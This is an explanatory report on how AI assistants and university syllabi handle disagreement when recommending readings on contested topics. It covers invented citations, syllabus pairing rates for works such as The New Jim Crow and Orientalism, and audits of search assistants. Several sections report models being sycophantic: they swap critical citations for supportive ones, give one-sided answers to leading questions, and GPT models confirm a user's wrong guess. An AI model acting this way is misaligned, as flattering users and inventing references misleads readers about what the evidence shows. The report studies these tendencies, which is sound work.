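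Recent models still invent many references when they answer without search. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* tested GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 on neurocritical care, a small medical specialty, and more than a quarter of the references matched no real publication. Grok 4 invented half of its references in this test and none in the surgical study. Search is a likely reason for the difference, but the questions also differed, and the surgical study compared whole products rather than the same model with search on and off. Newer models have replaced several of those tested and may invent fewer references without search.

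The number of invented references in published papers kept growing while search tools spread. This doesn't show that the tools failed, because more researchers were using language models, and it isn't possible to tell from the audits which references came from a model with search.

Search doesn't remove the problem completely, because the model still writes the final list and can add titles from memory. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* attributes lower rates in some tools to validation steps but predicts that invented references will persist for this reason. Tay explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that academic search tools use a fixed collection of known papers, so their software can check each reference against it. An assistant that searches the open web has no such collection.

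The web also contains references to works that don't exist. Tay describes a nonexistent paper with 43 citations in Google Scholar, and notes that such references are older than language models. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* found a growing number of them online. An assistant that searches for such a title may find it in several real bibliographies, so a reader who wants to be sure the work exists needs to find the work itself, or a publisher's or library's record of it.

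## How often models cite a work in order to disagree

A real book on the right subject can still mislead a newcomer who doesn't know that most experts reject it. A high citation count doesn't show that a work is accepted, because it includes citations that criticize the work. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* examined 1,153 works that cited a fraudulent paper linking vaccination to autism, and found that 72.7 percent cited it negatively and only 8.2 percent affirmed it.

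Liu and colleagues, whose findings on citation counts appear earlier, designed their experiment mainly to test whether models disagree with other work as often as human authors do. For each gap, the models had to name works and write the missing sentence, so the researchers could compare it with the sentence a person had written there.

### The three labels

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, acted as a judge. It read each sentence with its surrounding text, but not the titles of the cited works, and chose one of three labels:

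- Supporting: the cited work offers evidence, methods or findings in line with the citing paper.
- Contrasting: the cited work is a competing approach, a contradictory finding, or an older method that the paper improves on or disagrees with.
- Mentioning: the cited work is there for background, with no clear support or contrast.

The "contrasting" category includes some very mild sentences. One of the paper's own examples is only a statement that certain methods pick out relevant passages from a text and are more efficient.

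To check the judge, three people labelled 90 of the human-written sentences without seeing its answers. The judge matched their majority view 73 percent of the time. It found 80 percent of the sentences they called contrasting, and they agreed with 67 percent of the sentences it called contrasting. (The paper's limitations section says that the labels were not validated against human judgment, but an appendix describes this check.)

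A model might also rate other models' writing as friendlier than it is, so the same people labelled the replacement sentences GPT-5.1 had written for 77 of the 90 gaps. In those gaps, the majority labelled 26 percent of the human sentences as contrasting, compared with 18 percent of GPT-5.1's. The judge's figures were 35 and 19 percent. The drop in people's labels was half as large as the judge's, and in this small sample it amounts to about six sentences. The rise in supporting sentences, from 37 to 55 percent, was clearer.

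### Fewer objections and more support

Among human authors' sentences, 19 percent contrasted with the work they cited, 21 percent supported it and 60 percent only mentioned it. All six models wrote a smaller share of contrasting sentences, between 10.7 and 17.2 percent.

| Writer | Share of sentences that were contrasting | Share of human contrasting sentences that stayed contrasting |
|---|---|---|
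| Human authors | 19% | n/a |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17% | 51% |
| GPT-5.1 | 14% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 14% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11% | 35% |

When a human-written sentence was contrasting, the model's replacement was supporting in 12.5 to 31.1 percent of cases. The opposite change, from supporting to contrasting, happened in only 3.6 to 7.6 percent.

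Nobody could fill every gap correctly, because the neighbouring sentences don't fully determine the missing one. Liu and colleagues didn't ask human experts to try, so we don't know how many objections a person would have recovered.

The models seem to favour agreement more than their settings would explain. The researchers set them to choose the most likely words, which can exaggerate whatever is already most common, in this case neutral sentences. That could also reduce the number of contrasting sentences, but it should make supporting sentences rarer too. Five of the six models wrote more supporting sentences than the human authors did, and GPT-5.1 wrote about twice as many.

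Giving GPT-5.1 more context didn't make it write contrasting sentences more often. The researchers tested it on 600 gaps, a third of which had held contrasting sentences. Its share of contrasting sentences stayed at 10 to 11 percent when it was given the whole paragraph, and then the paper's abstract as well. With live web search, the share was still about 10 percent. These tests used a second judge that finds fewer contrasting sentences, so the shares are probably somewhat low, but they barely changed between conditions.

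In discussion sections, where authors argue about what their results mean, human authors wrote contrasting sentences 1.16 times as often as their average across sections. The models' averages were already lower, and in discussion sections they wrote contrasting sentences only 0.49 to 0.89 times as often as those averages. This is a bad sign for contested topics, where much of the disagreement is about interpretation.

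Liu and colleagues suggest that the cause may be sycophancy, models' tendency to be agreeable, which researchers have documented in other tasks. They also note that academic authors usually phrase criticism politely, which models may imitate and exaggerate. The experiment doesn't test either explanation.

### A critic replaced by one of its targets

One of the gaps comes from *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (2025), which describes an AI agent that works alongside people in real time. The gap follows a sentence about how researchers have used theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and intend, to improve how AI systems reason when they collaborate with people.

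In the hidden sentence, the human authors objected that language models lack "functional" theory of mind because their reasoning about others doesn't carry over into their decisions. GPT-5.1 wrote instead that recent work had shown abilities like theory of mind emerging in language models. It cited a 2023 paper by Kosinski, whose title suggests that theory of mind may have emerged spontaneously.

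The human authors cited *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024), but GPT-5.1 replaced it with Kosinski's paper, one of the works that *Position* criticizes. Riemer and colleagues had language models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. The models predicted the opponent's next move correctly more than 90 percent of the time, but most of them chose their own moves little better than at random. Riemer and colleagues conclude that tests of prediction alone are misleading, and they list Kosinski's paper among the studies that rely on tests designed for humans.

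*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports the strong claim that theory of mind had emerged and notes that others soon contested it. A newcomer would want to read both the claim and the objection. A person might have made the same guess as GPT-5.1, because the neighbouring sentences contained no sign of an objection. GPT-5.1 also rated its own confidence as low.

The example also shows that a contrasting citation doesn't always express disagreement with the cited work. The human authors agreed with Riemer and colleagues and cited them to dispute a different claim. A reading list on a contested topic needs this kind of citation most, because it leads the reader to a critic.

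### Newer and less famous works

When human authors wrote contrasting sentences, they cited newer and less famous work than they otherwise did.

| Label of the human sentence | Average citations of the cited works | Average age of the cited works |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting | 322 | 2.25 years |
| Supporting | 583 | 2.93 years |
| Mentioning | 670 | 3.07 years |

The age pattern also appears outside language technology. *Investigating Disagreement in the Scientific Literature* (Lamers, Boyack and colleagues, 2021) searched about four million papers from many fields for phrases that signal disagreement, such as "no consensus", and found that newer papers were more likely to be cited with those phrases.

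The models chose older work than human authors did for all three labels, and the gap was largest for contrasting citations, at 1.6 to 3.3 years. One reason is that a model can't recall a paper that came out after its training data ended, while human authors often dispute papers from the previous year. This only partly explains the difference, because among works from before 2024, which all six models could have learned about, the gap was still 0.4 to 1.0 years larger for contrasting citations than for the others.

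For every model, the gap between the citation counts of the works it chose and those of the human choices was largest for supporting citations and much smaller for contrasting ones. The range given earlier, 1.3 to 4.5 times the human citation counts, seems to apply to supporting citations. For contrasting citations, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude 3.5 Haiku chose works with 0.88 and 0.78 times as many citations as the human choices. According to the paper's abstract, disagreement amplifies the preference for both older and more popular work, but the results show this only for older work.

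Models may still pass over little-known critics. Liu and colleagues compared the contrasting sentences that models wrote with those that people wrote, which were often in different places. When a model replaces an objection with an endorsement, its choice counts as a supporting citation, the category in which the preference for famous work is strongest. The most useful figure here would be the fame of the works that replaced the human authors' contrasting citations, but the researchers don't report it.

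A preference for famous work would not exclude all criticism, because some critical work is famous too. *Did AI get more negative recently?* found that AI papers critical of earlier work received more citations than the average paper from the same year. But *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science* (2024) found that critical letters in *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS* had little visibility, and that the replies to them had even less. A model that lists works without searching is more likely to name a well-known critical paper than a letter to a journal.

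### Beyond the author's own circle

The models' choices were broader than the human ones in one respect, as they went further outside the citing authors' circle of collaborators. Liu and colleagues built a network of 2.1 million researchers, linking those who had published together between 2015 and 2024, and counted the steps between citing and cited authors. A self-citation is zero steps, citing a direct collaborator is one, and citing a collaborator's collaborator is two. Human citations averaged 3.40 steps, and the models' averaged 3.65 to 3.89.

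The difference was clearest in how often they cited self-authored work or work by direct collaborators. Human authors did this in 7 to 10 percent of cases, most often in supporting sentences. For the models, the figure was 0.5 to 1.6 percent, whatever the label.

This result is unsurprising because a model has no collaborators and the prompts didn't name the paper's authors. It still matters for reading lists, because an expert might recommend friends' books. But an author the expert doesn't know may defend the same position as a friend, and close colleagues are sometimes the people who know the subject best. The researchers could place only 26.5 percent of the human citations in the network, and 14.5 to 25.5 percent of the models'. Authors with few publications were the most likely to be missing.

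### From technical papers to public disputes

A request for a reading list differs from this experiment because the model doesn't have to fit a sentence into someone else's argument, and the user can ask for critics, which the researchers didn't test. The figures on age, fame and social distance also leave out every reference that matched no record, including 60 percent of Claude 3.5 Haiku's. However, the main patterns in age and fame persisted in the 12,556 gaps where the human authors and all six models each had at least one matched reference.

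Several of the models were already old when the paper came out, but newer ones have related problems. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) gave tools based on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 all 102 articles from a published review of the Spanish plume, a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. The instructions told the tools not to call anything a consensus unless the articles demonstrated it. Two experts read the results without knowing which tool had written each one. All three tools described areas of agreement with more confidence than the articles justified, and one claimed "absolute consensus". The study covers only one subject, and a question about agreement may invite overstatement. But the tools had been given every article, so the problem wasn't a failure to find dissenting work.

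Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on a similar task in *RWGBench*. They gave it 100 AI papers without their related-work sections, along with the references cited there, and had it write those sections. A program then sorted the citations by role, such as giving background, extending a method or pointing out a difference. On a scale where 1 means the roles matched the authors' exactly, GPT-5.5 scored 0.35 to 0.48, about the same as when it worked from search results. So it didn't use the works as the authors had, even when it was given the right ones. Xie and colleagues don't give a separate result for disagreement, and they didn't test how closely a second human writer would match the first.

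The larger uncertainty is whether disagreement between technical papers resembles a public controversy. Lamers and colleagues found explicit disagreement in only 0.06 percent of citing sentences in mathematics and computer science, far below the 19 percent that the judge labelled contrasting. Their method deliberately counts only unmistakable phrases of disagreement, so it misses many disputes. Even so, the large gap suggests that most of the contrasting sentences compare methods rather than dispute conclusions. The rate in the social sciences and humanities was ten times as high, at 0.61 percent. A model could leave out more disagreement in those fields, but the experiment by Liu and colleagues didn't include them.

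*Selective and deceptive citation in the construction of dueling consensuses* (Beers, Nguyễn and colleagues, 2023) compared citations in scientists' papers with those in articles, videos and posts shared on Twitter during the COVID-19 dispute over masks. Citations counted as negative only if they urged readers to disregard at least part of the cited work. By that measure, 1.3 percent of the citations in scientists' papers were negative, compared with 6 percent in the material shared on Twitter. Scientists tended to cite papers from the same field together, while the sources shared on Twitter grouped papers by whether they seemed to favour or oppose masks.

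The rate of negative citations was 9 percent on websites that opposed masks or reported negative findings about them, and 4 percent on the others. The higher rate didn't make those sites fairer. Some of the anti-mask sites had whole sections refuting studies from the other side. They also relied on a 2015 paper that cautioned against cloth masks in hospitals, although its lead author published at least ten pieces arguing for masks during the pandemic. A reading list could likewise include critics of every famous book and still misrepresent some of those critics' views.

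## How university syllabi pair famous books with their critics

University syllabi can serve as a human baseline for reading lists on contested topics, because professors also choose readings for people who are new to a subject. *Closed Classrooms*, a working paper by Shields, Avnur and Muravchik (2025), counts how often professors who assign a famous work also assign someone who disagrees with it. It covers disputes over racial bias in American criminal justice, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and the ethics of abortion. On the first two, few syllabi included the critics the researchers looked for. On abortion, more than a third of the syllabi with the best-known essay also included one from the other side.

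### Counting pairs of books

The counts come from Open Syllabus, a non-profit that collects English-language syllabi, mainly by crawling public university websites. Its software finds titles in each document, matches them to library catalogues and records which titles appear together. More than 14 million of the syllabi include readings.

Shields and colleagues used citation counts and their own knowledge of the literature to pick the works that had done most to shape each dispute. They then named the leading critics of each work and looked up how many syllabi included both the work and one of those critics. The critic pairing rate is the share of syllabi containing a work that also contain one of its named critics.

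For criminal justice they started with Michelle Alexander's *The New Jim Crow* (2010), which argues that the war on drugs created a new system of racial control. The law professor James Forman Jr. replied in a 2011 essay. Forman also opposes the drug war, but he objected that Alexander neglects violent crime, black Americans' own views on punishment, and class differences among them. To avoid blaming professors for omitting an essay that didn't exist yet, the researchers counted only syllabi from 2012 onward. Alexander's book was on 4,309 of these, and 149 syllabi had both works:

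149 ÷ 4,309 = 0.0346, or 3.46 percent

The two numbers may not cover quite the same syllabi. The database has 5,389 syllabi with Alexander's book, and the calculation leaves out 1,080 of them. Those are too many to come from the book's first two years, since only 551 date from the next three, so most are probably undated. The paper's appendix reports the same 149 pairings as 2.8 percent of all 5,389 syllabi, so the problem makes little difference.

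| Famous work | Critic or opponent | Share of the famous work's syllabi that have the critic | Share of the critic's syllabi that have the famous work |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Jim Crow* | Forman, essay (2011) | 3.46% | 82% |
| *The New Jim Crow* | Forman, *Locking Up Our Own* | 3.45% | 56% |
| *The New Jim Crow* | Pfaff, *Locked In* | 2.01% | 72% |
| *The New Jim Crow* | Fortner, *Black Silent Majority* | 1.56% | 72% |
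| *The New Jim Crow* | Sharkey, *Uneasy Peace* | 0.46% | 26% |
| *The New Jim Crow* | Pfaff, article (2014) | 0.08% | 75% |
| *Orientalism* | Huntington, *The Clash of Civilizations* | 4.76% | 8.5% |
| *Orientalism* | Lewis, "The Question of Orientalism" | 1.12% | 73.2% |
| *Righteous Victims* | Karsh, *Fabricating Israeli History* | 11.8% | 54.7% |
| *Palestinian Identity* | Karsh, *Fabricating Israeli History* | 7.8% | 41.0% |
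| "A Defense of Abortion" | Marquis, "Why Abortion Is Immoral" | 35.5% | 74.8% |

### Why the reverse rates are so high

The last column shows that 82 percent of the syllabi that include Forman's essay also include Alexander's book. Shields and colleagues conclude that the few professors who assign the critics mostly do so to widen the discussion, not to replace one orthodoxy with another.

The gap between 3.46 and 82 percent mostly reflects how much more often professors assign Alexander's book than Forman's essay. Both rates count the same 149 syllabi, which assign both works. Those 149 are 82 percent of the syllabi with Forman's essay, so only about 182 syllabi in the database include it. Even if all of them had included Alexander's book, the lower rate would have been just 4.2 percent.

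The reverse rate also depends on the kind of critic. Forman's essay and Bernard Lewis's "The Question of Orientalism" each respond to a particular book and are hard to teach without it. Patrick Sharkey's book on the fall in crime makes sense by itself, and its reverse rate is much lower.

### What accompanies *The New Jim Crow*

The most common companions are Angela Davis's *Are Prisons Obsolete?* (6.5 percent of syllabi), Ta-Nehisi Coates's *Between the World and Me* (5.8 percent) and Michel Foucault's *Discipline and Punish* (5.8 percent). Shields and colleagues say that most of the companions reinforce Alexander's argument, and that the leading ones are by writers who find the West "far more irredeemably evil" than she does. That last claim is a political judgment, and it doesn't fit all of the fifty most common companions, which include a guide to academic writing and Martin Luther King's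 "Letter from Birmingham Jail".

Forman's essay ties for twelfth on that list. Because professors assign Alexander's book in many kinds of courses, no single work accompanies it often, so a pairing rate of 3 percent is less unusual than it sounds.

A better measure would be how often a syllabus includes any critic. The database's tools couldn't calculate this, but the published counts set an upper limit. Alexander's book appears with the six critical works in the table 347 times in total, which would be 8.1 percent of the syllabi since 2012 if no syllabus had more than one of them. The limit is higher for recent years, when professors had more critics to choose from. If all 347 pairings dated from 2018 or later, they would make up 14 percent of that period's 2,438 syllabi. So at least 86 percent of recent syllabi with Alexander's book had none of the six, though they may have had critics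 the researchers didn't look for.

Syllabi paired Coates's memoir with its critics even less often. Shields and colleagues checked the 100 texts most often assigned with it and found none that fundamentally challenged its account of racial inequality, although writers such as Thomas Chatterton Williams and Glenn Loury have disputed that account.

The researchers offer a partial explanation for these one-sided lists. About 27 percent of the assignments of *The New Jim Crow* come from English, social work, philosophy, education and theology, where professors may not know the research on crime. No English syllabus in the database included Fortner's book or Pfaff's *Locked In*. But most of the assignments come from fields closer to the subject, and the researchers think one-sided lists are the norm there too.

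### *Orientalism* and the histories of the conflict

Edward Said's *Orientalism* (1978) argues that Western writers portrayed the East as inferior and so helped to justify dominating it. It is on nearly 16,000 syllabi, and only 15 works in the database appear on more. Works often assigned with it include Said's own *Culture and Imperialism* (on 12.1 percent of those syllabi) and Benedict Anderson's *Imagined Communities* (11.4 percent). Samuel Huntington's *The Clash of Civilizations*, which predicts conflict between Islamic and Western countries, is on 4.76 percent. Each of the other critics the researchers tested is on about 1 percent or less.

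These figures are weak evidence about how professors teach the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Shields and colleagues acknowledge that *Orientalism* isn't narrowly about Israel, but they chose it for its influence on how academics see the conflict. However, 23 percent of its assignments are in English literature, and a professor teaching Victorian novels has little reason to assign Huntington. The researchers also say that for most students, college teaching on the conflict "begins and ends with Orientalism", but the database can't show this because it doesn't record who takes which courses.

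The books about the conflict itself are a better test. Seven appear on more than 500 syllabi each, including Rashid Khalidi's *Palestinian Identity*, Benny Morris's *Righteous Victims* and Avi Shlaim's *The Iron Wall*. Shields and colleagues describe the writers as among Israel's strongest academic critics, though the description fits some better than others. The researchers call Morris the hardest to characterize and note that some scholars sympathetic to Zionism found *Righteous Victims* roughly balanced.

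Efraim Karsh's *Fabricating Israeli History* attacks the "new historians", a group including Morris and Shlaim who challenged the traditional Israeli account of the country's founding. For six of the commonly assigned histories, 7.8 to 11.8 percent of the syllabi that include the history also include Karsh's book. It came out in 1997, before Morris's *Righteous Victims* and Shlaim's *The Iron Wall*, so it disputes their earlier work.

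Karsh's rates are higher than Forman's, but these courses also draw on a smaller set of books. Charles D. Smith's textbook is on 29.8 percent of the syllabi with *Palestinian Identity*, nearly four times Karsh's share. Relative to the most common companion in each case, Karsh appears less often than Forman. Other books that present Israel's side are even rarer. Daniel Gordis's *Israel* is on 28 syllabi in the database, compared with 595 for a textbook by James Gelvin that covers many of the same topics.

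### Abortion, the most balanced of the three

In "A Defense of Abortion" (1971), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argues that a fetus has no right to the use of a woman's body, whatever its moral status. She asks readers to imagine waking up attached to a famous violinist who needs their kidneys for nine months, and concludes that they may detach themselves. The essay is on 2,526 syllabi. Don Marquis's "Why Abortion Is Immoral", which argues for the opposite conclusion, is the text most often assigned with it and appears on 35.5 percent of those syllabi.

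Marquis opposes Thomson's position, but, as Shields and colleagues point out, his essay doesn't directly critique hers. Philosophers who do critique her argument are rarely assigned. Christopher Kaczor's book is on 29 syllabi and Patrick Lee's is on two. Even if all 31 also included Thomson's essay, the pairing rate would be 1.2 percent, lower than Forman's. Abortion courses are the most balanced of the three only if an opponent counts as a critic. Counting opponents seems more useful for a newcomer, who needs to learn that the other position exists before studying a rebuttal of Thomson's argument.

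The researchers found one prominent work, Francis Beckwith's *Defending Life*, that professors assign only alongside works with the same moral outlook. The book argues against abortion and appears on 48 syllabi, almost all from Christian colleges.

Nearly 90 percent of the assignments of Thomson's essay are in philosophy, and Shields and colleagues credit the discipline's habit of teaching competing arguments for the balance. The subject of gender doesn't seem to explain it, because they found that professors almost never assign Judith Butler's *Gender Trouble* with works that challenge it. Length may help, since a class can read two essays in a week more easily than two books. But brevity isn't enough, as John Pfaff's six-page article criticizing Alexander appears with her book only three times.

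### What the counts miss

Open Syllabus estimates that it holds syllabi for about 6 percent of recent US courses, and it doesn't know how representative they are. Shields and colleagues expect public syllabi to be, if anything, more balanced than private ones, because professors with politicized syllabi have more reason to hide them. Their explanation is plausible but untested, and universities may decide what goes online without asking individual professors.

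The database counts suggested reading as well as required reading, which could make syllabi look more balanced than the courses were. It also misses some titles. If it missed one in ten mentions of Forman's essay, the true pairing rate would be about 3.8 percent. A seminar counts as much as a large online course, and a professor who repeats a course can account for several of the 149 pairings.

The researchers couldn't limit the pairings to one country. This matters little for Alexander and Thomson, since over 70 percent of the assignments of their work are in the United States. But about three-quarters of the syllabi with *Orientalism* come from other countries. Shields and colleagues answer that English-speaking universities hire from the same pool of academics, and that pro-Israel works are so scarce in the database that American courses couldn't be using many of them.

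Syllabi also don't record what happens in class. A professor can explain Forman's objections in a lecture without assigning his essay. The researchers reply that a lecture is no substitute for reading the critics, and ask whether defenders of current practice would accept the reverse, with the critics on thousands of syllabi and Alexander or Said on few. A person who gets a reading list from an AI assistant, though, may have no lecturer to explain the objections it leaves out.

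### Criticism and replies

In The College Fix's *Large-scale syllabi study finds professors only teach left-wing side of controversial issues*, Shields says that nobody has challenged the study's basic findings. The headline overstates those findings. According to the paper, a minority of professors do teach the controversies, and many of the critics missing from syllabi on criminal justice and Israel come from the left and centre.

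The most relevant criticism of the method concerns a later study, in which Shields and a historian searched 85,000 syllabi from the University of Texas at Austin for works on social class. Van Galen (2026), in *The Invisibility of Class in the Curriculum*, agrees that colleges neglect class, but objects to drawing broad conclusions from searches for a few terms without talking to the instructors. She also distrusts the choice of key works, because neither researcher is a sociologist and because citation counts rise with a work's age and the amount of criticism it attracts.

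The last point hardly weakens *Closed Classrooms*, which set out to find works that had attracted criticism. The point about expertise is more serious. Shields and Muravchik are professors of government and Avnur is a philosopher, and their results depend on which critics they recognized. For example, Zachary Lockman's *Contending Visions of the Middle East: The History and Politics of Orientalism* is on 430 of the syllabi that include Said's *Orientalism*, more than twice as many as Lewis's essay. Judging by its title, Lockman's book introduces students to the dispute, but the researchers don't count it among the critics.

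Another objection is that professors shouldn't have to include every side. An essay in Public Discourse quotes and disputes the scholar Lisa Siraganian's argument that universities rightly stop presenting alternatives once they have established the truth. Shields and colleagues would exclude flat-earth theories and Holocaust denial for similar reasons, but they say their three disputes are different because well-informed people still disagree about them. They also cite John Stuart Mill's argument that people who can't answer the other side have no good grounds for preferring their own. They accept that one-sided courses could be fine if a university offered enough of them on different sides.

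Some colleagues told Shields they feared the study would embolden the Trump administration. He replied that nothing the researchers wrote would change what Trump does, and that teaching the disputes is the best protection against future attacks on universities. Politicians have used the results. An Ohio Senate page cites them in defence of Senate Bill 1, a state law on higher education, and quotes an article in which Shields and Avnur call college teaching "politically one-sided to an extreme". The working paper draws a more cautious conclusion, limited to the cases it covers. Most courses don't cover these subjects at all. A separate Open Syllabus analysis found that only 3 percent of US classes mention race.

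### If a model copied these teachers

Shields and colleagues studied professors, not language models, so any conclusion about AI assistants is an inference. Open Syllabus collects most of its syllabi from public web pages, so a model trained on web text has probably learned from some of them. A model that paired texts at the same rates as the professors would include Forman's essay in about 3 of every 100 lists that include *The New Jim Crow*, and Marquis's essay in about 35 of every 100 that include Thomson's.

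Models tend to overrepresent common choices, though, which could change both figures. If a model always added the three most common companions, it would list Davis, Coates and Foucault with Alexander's book and never include her critic Forman. With Thomson's essay, it would always include her opponent Marquis.

Syllabi are also only a small part of what models learn from. Reviews and encyclopedia articles often describe objections to a famous book, so a model could name Forman more often than professors do. But models write fewer objections than human authors when they fill in missing citations, which suggests they could name him less often. Even a model that matched the professors would leave Forman off about 97 of every 100 lists that included Alexander.

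## Assistants that search the web on disputed questions

Assistants that search the web invent far fewer works, but each step of a search can leave out real ones. Researchers have tested these steps with news, factual questions and debate questions rather than requests for books, so the evidence is indirect.

### Where sources drop out

Some assistants search the web much more often than others. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 real user prompts to four models. GPT-5.3 searched for 140 of them, DeepSeek-V4 Flash for 584, Grok 4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. If two people ask different assistants the same question, one may therefore get a reading list from the model's memory and the other a list from the web.

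When an assistant searches the web, it turns the request into short queries. In one study of conversations donated by users, nearly 80 percent of prompts had more than 20 words, while almost all the queries had fewer than 15. A request for "the best books on gun control, including some that disagree with each other" could easily lose the part about disagreement this way, although the researchers didn't check for that.

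The search engine then ranks the pages it finds. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) summarizes research showing that search engines favour pages that are already popular, which can amplify dominant viewpoints even when the query is neutral. Answers can also omit prominent sources. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) examined 287 web-search answers from a public information service in Iceland and found that none cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. Low ranking is one possible reason, and another is that some sites block automated readers.

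Finally, the model chooses which results to open and which to cite. The order of the results can affect this choice, as Xiao and Yu (2026) found in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*. They wrote short documents about fictional people and events, so that models couldn't answer from memory. The first page of results always contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one irrelevant document. Putting the wrong document first instead of second made nine of the ten models give the wrong answer more often. The increase was 26 percentage points for Claude Opus 5 and 45.5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol.

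When the researchers gave the models all the evidence in full instead of having them search for it, the order of the evidence had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models. Opus 5 never gave the wrong answer after opening the right document, but it often didn't open that document. The models could make only three searches or document openings per question, so they had few chances to recover from a bad start. Still, if one position on a disputed question dominates the top results, an assistant may not read far enough to find the others.

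A user can't reconstruct all this from the links under an answer. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) describes an audit that distinguishes the pages an assistant apparently visited from the ones it cited. Amani and colleagues also found that assistants' citations were strongly skewed toward popular pages.

### One-sided answers to debate questions

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested how search assistants handle disputes. In August 2025, they asked nine public systems 168 debate questions from ProCon, a website that presents arguments on both sides of controversial issues. Some of the systems were ordinary search assistants, and others were "deep research" modes, which run many searches and write a long report.

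GPT-5 split each answer into statements and labelled each as agreeing with the question's premise, disagreeing with it or neutral. The researchers counted an answer as one-sided unless it contained both agreeing and disagreeing statements. This test is easy to pass, because one sentence of objection in a long report is enough.

They also measured how many relevant statements had no support in any source the system listed, using both the debate questions and another 135 questions from experts in various fields.

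| System | One-sided answers | Statements per answer | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 54.7% | 142 | 12.5% |
| You.com, deep research | 63.1% | 53 | 74.6% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 63.1% | 30 | 97.5% |
| GPT-5, web search | 69.7% | 35 | 58.9% |
| Gemini, deep research | 80.1% | 24 | 53.6% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 94.8% | 37 | 90.2% |

GPT-5's research mode did best on both measures, but its answers were by far the longest, which makes the one-sidedness test easier to pass. If each statement had a 1 percent chance of disagreeing with the premise, an answer with 142 statements would contain at least one disagreement about 76 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for an answer with 24 statements. Length doesn't fully explain the results, though, because Copilot's answers were longer than Gemini's and more often one-sided.

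The wording of the questions probably matters more, because they were leading questions, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" Someone who asks this is asking for one side's arguments, and a one-sided answer provides them. In the paper, GPT-5's research mode produced arguments for a ban on bottled water when asked why we should ban it, and against a ban when asked why we should not, which the researchers call sycophantic. They didn't test neutral versions of the questions or ask human experts to answer the leading ones, so we don't know how much of the one-sidedness came from the wording.

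The figures for unsupported statements are rougher. GPT-5 judged whether each source supported each statement, and its judgments correlated only moderately (0.62) with those of human annotators. The software also couldn't read about 15 percent of the pages, so a statement whose only support was behind a paywall would count as unsupported.

Perplexity's 97.5 percent is particularly hard to believe. Its answers averaged about seven relevant statements, so at that rate only about one answer in six would contain a supported relevant statement. Yet the same table implies about six citations per answer and lists 58 percent of them as accurate. The 97.5 and 58 percent figures could both be right only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements the judge considered irrelevant.

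### When the user suggests an answer

All the tested companies have since updated their systems, and no one seems to have repeated DeepTRACE on the models of late 2026. The experiment by Xiao and Yu gives newer evidence on how leading questions affect a search. In some trials, they added a wrong guess to a factual question: "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?"

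The guess lowered accuracy by 42 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.5 points for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. It had no detectable effect on Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Sonnet 4.6. The two GPT models failed mainly because their searches found evidence against the guess less often. The share of trials in which they found any fell by 41 points for Sol and 55.5 points for Luna.

This may reflect how the search tool worked rather than a desire to please the user. The tool matched keywords, so a query containing the guessed name would return documents about that person. Xiao and Yu couldn't separate this effect from a preference for confirming evidence. Either way, someone looking for books would get much the same result, because a query for "why rent control fails" will mostly find writers who think it fails.

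The researchers also told the models to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis. Both GPT models became more accurate, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next improved by 23 points. MiniMax M2.5 opened opposing evidence more often but became 10.5 points less accurate. The instruction can therefore help an assistant find opposing evidence without ensuring that it uses that evidence. The questions in this test had right answers, which many disputed questions lack.

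### Fewer news outlets than Google News

Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) tested neutral requests in *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*. Every day for a week in May 2025, they asked three models for the ten latest news articles on each of 24 subjects, including the Gaza war and US tariffs. About half the subjects came from ProCon's list of controversies. The researchers ran the same searches on Google News for comparison.

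| System | Different outlets per subject | Different outlets overall | Articles listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | 19.8 | 291 | 1,677 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15.2 | 117 | 860 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.1 | 157 | 1,252 |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.1 | 127 | 1,657 |

GPT-4o mini listed almost as many articles as Google News but from fewer than half as many outlets. It used each outlet about 13 times on average, compared with about 6 for Google News. The researchers calculated the Gini index, which is 0 when every outlet appears equally often and approaches 1 when a few outlets account for nearly all the articles. Only GPT-4o mini spread its articles significantly less evenly across outlets than Google News did. Gemini listed fewer outlets per subject, but the difference was not statistically significant.

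The results on reliability depend on who rates the outlets. According to Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news sources, GPT-4o mini chose more factual outlets than Google News did, Claude chose slightly less factual ones, and Gemini's were about as factual. According to Wikipedia editors' list of reliable sources, all three models chose more reliable outlets than Google News did. The two lists cover different outlets, which may partly explain the disagreement.

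On average, GPT-4o mini and Claude chose outlets somewhat to the political right of those on Google News, and Gemini chose outlets slightly to the left. These averages don't show how widely the outlets varied. Five far-left and five far-right outlets have the same average as ten centrist ones, but they would give a reader very different articles.

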